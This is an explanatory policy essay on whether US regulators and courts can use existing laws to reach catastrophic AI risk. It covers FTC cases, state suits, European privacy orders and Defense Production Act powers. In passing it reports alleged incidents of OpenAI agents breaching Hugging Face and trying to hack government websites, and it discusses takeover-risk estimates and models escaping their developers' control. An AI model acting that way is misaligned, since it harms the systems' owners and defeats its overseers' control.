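# Whether Government and Court Action Without New Legislation Reaches Catastrophic AI Risk

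## What counts as reaching catastrophic risk

A non-legislative lever, or lever for short, is a legal or practical power over AI companies that someone can use without a new statute, though it usually rests on an existing one. Governments, courts and private parties hold many of these levers. The US Commerce Department can restrict exports of a company's technology, a state attorney general can sue over deceptive claims, a public agency can attach conditions to the software it buys, and someone injured by a product can sue for damages.

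Government and court action without new legislation clearly works against some harms, including fraud. People who study AI policy disagree about whether it also reaches catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death, society-wide damage or lasting loss of human control. The disagreement centres on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones now available.

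### Why the question arises

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models. The Senate's bipartisan talks were stalled in late September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the two parties did not yet agree on a bill. Members of the new Congress elected in November want to regulate, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), but a bill must still survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

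One response to deadlock is to work on technical safety, which doesn't need legislators' consent. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company where ten employees worry seriously about a model acting against its developer's intentions and the rest do not. The ten might get 3% of the company's computing power, and they could install only safety measures that made nobody else's work harder. Shlegeris wants more research aimed at such cases, because there may be no more political will than this if advanced AI comes soon. Some readers replied that even this is too optimistic, because almost no useful safety measure leaves other people's work unaffected.

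The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years a technical research group, but *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (2025) quotes its conclusion that extinction is extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend frontier research. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of a think tank, cites safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much government action could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt tentatively put that risk at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction.

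Existing powers might let the government act on AI without a vote in Congress. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (2024), Klarman and Conner identify more than 80 steps that the executive branch could take under current law, and call waiting for Congress "a fool's errand". For example, the White House budget office could require federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of US workers, to test automated employment systems before using them. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also favours using existing agency powers in the near term, since federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector that will use AI. Its case study found that the Federal Aviation Administration could largely govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, with gaps in areas such as software assurance and pilot licensing.

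Others reach a similar position because they distrust new rules. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues that general law already governs conduct and harm, whatever the technology. For instance, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Chisholm would accept a rule written before anyone is hurt, but only if lawmakers name the danger and show why current law falls short.

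Critics think they can meet that demand. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) acknowledged that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, but held that the most sophisticated systems need regulation that acts before harm occurs. Klarman and Conner themselves concede that the steps they list are not sufficient, and the report behind their article, the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls new legislation "vital". If the government can use existing powers to make a company test a dangerous model or hold it back, a deadlocked legislature is a poor reason to give up on governance. Otherwise, people worried about catastrophe must either get a new statute passed or work on the models directly.

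### The old law behind each lever

"Non-legislative" action is action that requires no new statute. AI policy under both Presidents Biden and Trump has relied on executive action, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out, but an agency taking such action still needs an existing law that permits it.

The purpose of that law limits what officials can do with it. Export law concerns who receives a technology, especially which foreigners. Consumer protection law concerns how businesses treat their customers, and an injury claim ordinarily requires that someone has already been injured. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) use "regulatory debt" to mean what builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. Officials can apply an old power broadly, as the Commerce Department did in June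 2026 when it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. But LawAI's survey of the available authorities, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, gave "no" as its short answer to whether they could support complete federal oversight.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law written for frontier developers, is a new AI statute, so enforcing it does not count as action without new legislation. Its definition of catastrophe is still useful here.

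### Near-term harm and catastrophic risk

Near-term harm is injury already occurring to identifiable people or firms, such as fraud, privacy breaches or harm to children. The victims can be counted and can often sue. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, whether from people misusing AI or from the AI's own behaviour. A California State Assembly hearing paper contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with frontier risks that were, for the moment, speculative and remote but possibly existential.

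The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the model must have done one of several listed things. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says these include giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or a murder.

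These numbers are drafting choices. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, as another California State Assembly analysis shows. Other definitions use different criteria. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses whether the consequences are widespread and hard to reverse. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only outcomes that nobody could cause with existing tools and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy.

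### Two cases near the line

The same AI capability can cause both catastrophic and lesser harms. If a model helps a criminal break into a small clinic's computers and lock its files for ransom, the clinic is an identifiable victim and computer-crime law covers the act. The same skill, used against a regional power grid in winter, could kill a great many people.

SB 53's definition leaves some cases unclear. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small firms, the losses would total $2 billion, but it is debatable whether the thefts would count as a single incident. The definition lists cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously, so it might not cover a human attacker who followed a model's advice, even if the damage were enormous. Companies already face similar questions under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models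 to report "serious incidents" to regulators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public source of code for the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. Uncertainty about which incidents must be reported may be part of the reason.

When a chatbot encourages a user to attack someone, the harm is near-term, and the victim's family may have a claim. Even if sixty people died after sixty separate conversations, no single incident would pass the Californian threshold. But the fault behind those deaths might be that the developer released a model without knowing how it would behave, and the developer may do the same with a more dangerous model next year.

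In both cases, much depends on the remedy. A court that awards damages to one family, or an agency that has one phrase blocked, deals with an injury that has already happened. If the same death led to an order that the company test every new model for harmful behaviour, that order might prevent far greater harm. The reach of a legal action is therefore better judged by the conduct it changes than by the injury that prompted it. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* makes a related point about politics, arguing that several policies can satisfy both people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe.

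### Four questions to ask of a lever

1. Which danger does it address? A fraud suit against a frontier developer is still about fraud. Misuse by criminals, access by a foreign state and a model that escapes its developer's control are different dangers, and a power that reduces one may leave the others as they were.

2. Does it act before or after harm? Damages and fines come afterwards, though the prospect of them may make a company more careful beforehand. For a harm that nobody can reverse, only the effect beforehand is worth much.

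3. At which stage does it apply? A developer trains a model, often uses it inside the company (internal deployment), then releases it, and after that controls who has access. A rule about release does nothing about a dangerous model that is already at work on the company's own systems.

4. Does it compel, or only induce? CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* describes one example of each from the same few weeks of 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release. Within ten days of it came the export-control order to Anthropic, which was compulsory.

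To fully reach catastrophic risk, a government or court power must address a danger of that size before the harm occurs, at the stage where the danger arises, and strongly enough to make an unwilling developer comply. Few powers of any kind meet all these conditions. Those that meet only some can still be valuable. For example, an inducement that every leading company accepts may do more good than a command that a court soon strikes down. But an inducement is weakest against a company that refuses it, and that company may be the one that most needs restraining.

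### Testing, withdrawal and capability limits

People discussing government "control" over a model often confuse three different orders. One is an order to do pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone releases or uses it. This order produces information, but by itself it leaves the developer free to go ahead whatever the results.

An order to withdraw a model ends access for some or all of its users. The developer still has the model, and unless the order also covers internal use, its staff can keep running it and use it to help build a successor.

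A capability limit restricts how capable a model may become, or which abilities it may have, regardless of who uses it. Restricting a model to vetted American users is therefore not a capability limit.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would grant these powers in separate provisions, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One provision would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Another would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. A third would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that now tests frontier models by agreement with developers, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Evidence that an existing legal tool can be used to test models or block a release does not show that it can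 be used to limit how fast capabilities grow.

### Some legal terms

Whether a government or court action compels anyone depends on a few legal tools, including delegated authority, which is power that a legislature gives the executive by statute. A court can strike down an action that exceeds that authority. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gave the president power to collect information for national defence, and presidents passed that power on to the Commerce Department. The Biden administration relied on it to demand safety test results from AI developers, as LawAI recounts.

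A subpoena is a compulsory demand for documents or testimony. It can reveal what a company knew about a model, but it does not require the company to change the model or run new tests.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. The party asking for one must have a legal claim, so the judge normally tailors the order to the violation in that claim, not to AI risk in general.

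A negotiated settlement ends a case or investigation by agreement. Its terms are binding either as a contract or as part of a court or agency order, which carries stronger penalties for breach. Because the company consents, a settlement can include duties that a judge might not have imposed after a trial, such as outside audits of the company's safety testing.

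## The view that these levers stop at near-term harms

Most legal action against AI companies so far has been about false advertising, children's safety, private data and copied books. Critics of relying on existing law think this is because those laws can punish a company for harm its AI has already done, but can't make the company check whether its next model could do something far worse.

### The argument

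1. An official or private plaintiff needs a legal hook, meaning a specific legal wrong that the company has arguably committed. Building something dangerous is not automatically a legal wrong.

2. Under the laws that people have mostly used against AI companies, the wrong is usually an injury to someone identifiable, or a deception practised on them.

3. Enforcement therefore follows the injury or the deception. Before that, there is nobody to sue on behalf of and little to prove.

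4. Judges and agencies fit the remedy to the wrong. A company that lied about its product must stop lying, and one that took children's data must get their parents' consent.

5. So none of these laws can compel a developer to test a model for a harm that has not happened.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer has made no promises about pathogens, and nobody has used the model yet. A consumer protection lawyer would struggle to identify a victim, a false statement or a loss. All three might be easy to find after an outbreak, but by then a lawsuit would be of little use.

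The argument doesn't cover export controls or emergency powers, which don't require a victim. Fear of damages might lead a company to test more, but the company would still decide how much.

### False claims, and the case that went further

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of them concerned deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Other FTC targets included DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, and Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). The FTC ordered Workado to stop making claims it could not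 support. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

An order against unsupported claims gives a company some reason to test, because it needs evidence before it can repeat the claim. But the company can also comply by dropping the claim, and a developer that never said its model was useless to bioterrorists has no such claim to support.

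The FTC went further against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency alleged that the "likely only use" of Rytr's review generator was to help subscribers post fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. It did not accuse Rytr of posting any itself. A December 2024 settlement barred Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. The FTC had removed a function from an AI product because of what other people did with it. People who worry about the misuse of frontier models want something similar on a larger scale.

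The order lasted a year. In December 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by one of the two commissioners who had dissented, set it aside. The agency found that the alleged facts did not violate the statute and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the view that the law does not support condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The law firm Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), reads the decision as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculative downstream misuse. Much of the catastrophic risk from AI fits that description until a catastrophe happens, so the reversal supports the critics more strongly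 than fraud cases do.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that dealt more directly with testing. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", particularly for children. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer, but a company that had run no tests could comply fully by saying so.

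### Children, sexual images and deaths

State attorneys general have been more active than the FTC on harm to children. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that 44 of them wrote to OpenAI and other technology firms in August 2025 about sexual and manipulative conversations with minors. They told Meta that its chatbots' reported "romantic role-play" with children appeared to break state criminal laws. In the letter, they threatened to hold companies accountable but did not order them to do anything.

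In January 2026 California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter because its chatbot, Grok, was producing sexual images of real people without their consent. xAI said that month it had added measures to refuse such requests. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still seeking confirmation in February that the conduct had stopped, and that he said xAI continued to allow some sexualised content for paying subscribers. The letter dealt with only one kind of output and did not address what else xAI had failed to check before release.

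Florida brought a far broader case on June 1, 2026. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive practices statute and older doctrines such as negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, harmed teenagers' thinking and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent.

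In one paragraph of its complaint, Florida notes that the defendants have acknowledged that their product might lead to human extinction. The next paragraph begins "More immediately" and returns to self-harm and violence. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to test ChatGPT adequately, and argues that a safer design was available if the company had listened to its own scientists' recommendations on safety testing. Yet the specific orders it requested would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's risks and from collecting young children's data without consent. It also sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. As the critics' fourth step predicts, the state alleged a failure to test but asked for better warnings.

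Florida is conducting a separate criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the Florida Attorney General's Office said. By mid-June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI and had requested information on a wide range of topics. The company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

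Families have sued too, mostly for negligence and defective products. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in August 2025. A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The best-known earlier case, a Florida mother's 2024 suit against Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's suicide, ended in a settlement in January 2026. By then the company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court had ordered that change, so lawsuits can alter a product without a judgment, though this change addressed the kind of injury the families had sued over.

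### Privacy and copyright

European privacy regulators can suspend the use of personal data before anyone proves an injury. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

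Ireland's Data Protection Commission has intervened in AI training itself. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data and later made that commitment permanent, which ended the case. The commission opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. Meta had paused similar plans in June 2024 at the commission's request, but began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 after revising its notices and objection forms.

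These actions were fast and at least two of them were binding, but they concerned whose data a company used. A model trained without Europeans' social media posts may be just as good at writing malware, and ChatGPT was no less capable when it became available in Italy again.

Copyright claims also apply to training. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Another judge in the same court ruled for Meta that week, but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. A bill of that size could slow development at a company with less money, but only as a side effect, and a rival that had bought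 its books would owe nothing.

### How the cases score

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to each action.

| Action | Danger | Before or after harm | Stage | Compels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders on false AI claims, 2024–26 | Deceptive marketing | After the claim | Sale | Yes, as to claims and payments |
| FTC order against Rytr, 2024 | Fake reviews by users | Partly before | Release | Yes, until the FTC set it aside |
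| FTC chatbot study, 2025 | Harm to children | Both | Testing and release | Answers only |
| California's letter to xAI, 2026 | Sexual images | After | Release | No, but it threatens a suit |
| Florida's complaint, June 2026 | Deception, violence, harm to minors | After | Marketing and release | Only if Florida wins |
| Multistate inquiry, June 2026 | Wide-ranging | Unclear | Unclear | No change to a model |
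| Suits over deaths, 2024–26 | Suicide and violence | After | Release | Damages if successful; settlements by consent |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Misuse of personal data | Before proof of injury | Training data and access | Yes |
| Ireland's case against X, 2024 | Misuse of personal data | After some of the use | Training | Yes, through a commitment to the court |
| Anthropic's book settlement, 2025 | Copyright infringement | After | Training data | Yes, as to payment and deletion |

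The first column of answers gives the least support to the view that these laws reach catastrophe, because no action in the table was aimed mainly at a danger of that size. The other columns are more mixed. Some actions came before anyone had proved an injury, some applied to training, and several were compulsory.

### What the record can prove

The table lists what enforcers chose to do, which may be less than the law allowed. An attorney general with a limited budget will usually take a case with a grieving family and a clear statute over one about a hypothetical pandemic, even if both are legally possible. LawAI found little sign that the FTC wanted broader responsibility for AI safety, but noted in the same survey that the agency can sue over harm that is only likely, and can sometimes pursue a company whose product helps others deceive or harm consumers.

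The FTC's reversal in Rytr is harder to explain as a matter of choice, since the agency gave a legal reason for it. But the FTC had reached opposite conclusions about the same complaint under the same statute within about a year, and the commissioner who had dissented was now in charge. The agency could change its reading of the statute again. A court ruling that the original order was unlawful would be much stronger evidence.

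Until recently, there were also few incidents in which a frontier model had acted dangerously of its own accord, so enforcers had little to build a case on. An enforcement record gathered mostly before such incidents is weak evidence for the critics' conclusion that existing law can never reach catastrophic risk.

Some of the record contradicts the critics' premises. Italy did not wait for a user to be injured. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have had authority over OpenAI that requires neither injury nor deception, because they oversee nonprofits and OpenAI began as one. According to WHYY, they told the company in September 2025 that ensuring AI's safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. This authority depends on OpenAI's unusual history and would not extend to an ordinary company, but the critics' argument does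 not account for it.

Florida has since tested the conclusion itself by asking the state court on September 28, 2026 for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The motion also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot prolonging conversations. As evidence, Florida cited OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and trying to hack US government websites. It also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of those examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

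If a judge granted that request, an ordinary consumer protection suit would have placed a condition on building a model, before its release and before any catastrophe. The critics would be wrong about at least one lever. But the motion reflects only what an enforcer thinks the law might permit. Florida would need to connect agents that broke into Hugging Face or an Australian health site with deception or injury in Florida, and persuade the judge that limiting development is a suitable remedy. The state's lawyers rely partly on OpenAI's public support for restraint, arguing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

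The critics' weakest premise is that enforcement follows injury, because several regulators have acted or demanded information before any injury. Their premise that remedies match the wrong has held up in nearly every case that ended in an order, including the European ones. This record makes their conclusion a good prediction of what the next consumer or privacy case will do, but it doesn't establish that no such case could do more.

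### Whether small cases prepare for larger ones

Another reply is that these cases, though about near-term harm, are still useful preparation. Enforcers who investigate chatbots learn how AI companies work, obtain their internal documents and win rulings or settlements that later cases can build on. The California Attorney General's Office made a version of this claim in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), in which Bonta describes state enforcement as critical both for protecting people from "short-term dangers" and for "pioneering long-term solutions".

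Reuters reported that by February 2026 Bonta was hiring more in-house experts and building an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme while investigating xAI. After helping to oversee OpenAI's restructuring, California had also told the company of its "ongoing interest" in keeping OpenAI's products safe. This is a useful start, but the unacceptable conduct Bonta described was chatbots having sexual conversations with young people or telling them how to kill themselves. A team that can judge how a chatbot behaves towards a teenager may not be able to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

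The argument that these levers can produce better evidence rests on the FTC's power to demand it. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner who had pushed for the chatbot study, expected it to provide valuable information and noted that chatbot companies might have ignored warnings from their own employees. In October 2026 the FTC turned to safety incidents. Its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic ran to more than 50 pages each and sought marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By then the agency had a year's experience of questioning AI companies. It is unclear whether the earlier study improved the subpoenas, since the FTC could have issued them without it.

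Florida offers the clearest example of one case making the next one easier. Its June complaint was about children, shootings and misleading marketing. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026), and within weeks the state was using it to ask for controls on model development. Because the case was already open, Florida could bring new evidence about rogue agents to a judge almost at once, without filing a new complaint or fighting again over which court should hear it.

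The most encouraging precedent is in data security. The FTC had no general data security statute, so it argued that careless protection of customers' data was an unfair practice. LawAI found that most of these cases ended in settlements requiring specific security practices and outside audits, and that in a few notable privacy cases companies had to delete models built on illegally collected data. LawAI suggests that the FTC could seek similar terms from AI developers as a stopgap. An audit of safety testing would be far closer to what people worried about catastrophe want than a fine for false advertising. However, LawAI also cites commentators who consider the FTC's powers an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. Data security settlements also developed over a long series of separate failures, which let regulators learn from one breach and write better terms after the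 next. They may not get that chance if the first failure causes irreversible harm.

Losing a small case could also set a precedent that leaves enforcers with less power over frontier models than they have now. If the court hearing the widow's suit accepts OpenAI's free-speech defence, other developers will cite the ruling when an official tries to regulate how a model behaves. Techdirt already argues that the design choices behind a language model deserve the same constitutional protection as a publisher's editing.

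Greater capacity also doesn't determine how an agency will use it. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which developers would probably commit deception if they steered a model's answers towards aims that users don't expect without clearly disclosing it. The agency warned that companies could face federal enforcement if they alter outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A commission with more AI expertise could use it to demand better safety testing, or to discourage developers from complying with state laws that require such testing.

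## The view that older national-security laws already reach frontier models

Officials can use several older national-security laws before any harm occurs, because Congress wrote them so that presidents could prepare for wars, attacks and disasters. These laws require no victim or deception, unlike those behind most cases against AI companies so far. People who want to apply them to AI argue that their broad wording covers a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen, and that a president does not have to wait for a new statute.

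In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) surveyed whether these laws could support a complete system for licensing advanced AI chips and the creation and release of frontier models. Its short answer was "no", and it added that a president should not normally create such a system without Congress. The survey covers eleven groups of authorities in order of likely usefulness, from the Defense Production Act to federal controls on dangerous pathogens.

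But an official who only wants one dangerous model tested, or one release delayed, needs much less authority than full licensing would require, and some of the eleven powers might provide it. LawAI deliberately included unlikely candidates. It estimated how likely officials were to use each power, but not how likely a court was to uphold the result, so its ranking is a better guide to what a president might try than to what would work.

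### The Defense Production Act

Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence several times since passing the Act in 1950, and it now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California during the electricity crisis of 2000–01 and to speed up production of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

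Some current uses of the Defense Production Act have even less to do with defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. That flexibility helps the case for applying it to AI. But the pipeline money is a subsidy, which the recipient has no reason to challenge, whereas a developer that had to delay a release might well sue.

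Three parts of the Act matter most for frontier models.

Section 705 lets the Commerce Department obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and allows inspections of a company's records, premises and property. The department has mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defence. Officials could also use it to make a developer reveal what it is training, how it protects its models and what its safety tests have found, but the developer would not have to change anything.

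Title I gives the government two powers over production. The priorities power lets the government require a company to accept a federal contract and complete it ahead of other customers' orders. The allocations power lets the president direct where materials, services and facilities go. LawAI describes two ways to use these powers as a form of partial licensing. The government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that meet its safety requirements, or it could order other developers to put different work ahead of potentially dangerous models. Either approach would affect training, long before release.

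Official guidance partly supports this idea. The committee that coordinates the Title I powers says officials can use them to guard against events including terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. However, no president has used allocations since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used priorities to increase production, not to restrain it. Allocating a material also requires a finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might qualify during a shortage, but a finished model fits the scarcity requirement poorly because copying it costs almost nothing.

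Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, which gives members a defence against antitrust suits over anything they do to carry out the agreement. Rival developers that agreed to postpone a release could otherwise look like a cartel. Under an approved agreement, they could share warnings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards or even agree on how fast their training runs grow. Such agreements could achieve much more than section 705, but they would cover only companies that choose to join.

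### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration demanded safety test results in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a highly capable general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

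Companies had to report on three subjects, and to keep doing so:

- their training of such models, and the security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

The order did not name the section of the Act behind this demand, but its wording closely followed section 705. LawAI records that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, called the demand "a survey" that required companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data. The requirement was in effect by January 29, 2024, when *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) was published. Six months later the department still had not published details.

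Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether the demand was legal. They argued, among other things, that the Act concerns production rather than restriction. LawAI thought this argument weak but agreed that the order was an unusually aggressive peacetime use of section 705. Earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time, whereas this one had no end date.

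The reporting requirement ended anyway within about a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Trump needed no vote in Congress to do this. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could bring the reports back just as easily.

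Even while the order was in force, it required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests. As with the FTC's chatbot study, a developer that had never checked for a danger could comply by saying it had not.

The duty may still have encouraged testing, since few companies would want to tell the government that they had skipped an obvious check. It also gave officials early notice of a new model, which gave them more time to use other powers.

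### Renewals, and a threat against Anthropic

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress missed the September 30, 2025 deadline, and the Act lapsed from October to November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30. A stopgap funding act moved the expiration to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), and became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Defense Production Act was therefore still in force in the first week of December, days before it was due to expire.

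If the Defense Production Act lapsed again, Title I would expire, but some of the other powers described here would survive. Section 708 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the wording of section 705 suggests that officials could keep demanding information for two years after the Act ends.

A longer renewal might also weaken Title I. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president worried about a model that had not yet hurt anyone would have to declare an emergency before using that power.

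Since the Biden reporting rule ended, officials have threatened at least one AI company with the Act. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the ultimatum that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. The dispute was about how freely the government could use the company's models, not about testing them for danger. The threat suggests that officials think the Act applies to AI developers and that they might use it to override a developer's own restrictions, which could make a catastrophe more likely.

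### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies once a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national. Presidents have used the Act often, mainly to impose sanctions.

LawAI suggests that a president could use this law to make American developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions to an AI service abroad. The leading developers sell worldwide, so they would find this requirement hard to avoid. But it would apply only to foreign business, so a developer could still release the model to Americans or use it internally without any evaluation. The law also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.

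The requirement of a foreign threat is another difficulty. A president could plausibly point to foreign terrorists who might misuse a model, but the risk that an American model will escape its American developer's control has no obvious foreign source.

Executive Order 14110 used the emergency law more narrowly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud-computing companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that might be training a model useful for cyberattacks. The rule would have helped officials track foreign developers, but it would not have required American developers to test their models.

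Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a much blunter power. In a war or national emergency, the president can close or take control of devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The wording suits radio transmitters, but it arguably covers most of the computers and data centres that AI developers use.

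If a court accepted that reading, the president could shut down the machines running a dangerous model, even one the developer had never released. Few other existing laws could stop internal deployment so directly. LawAI thinks officials are unlikely to try it, because it would be unprecedented and courts might well reject it. Closing a data centre would also not show whether the model was in fact dangerous.

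### Conditions on federal contracts

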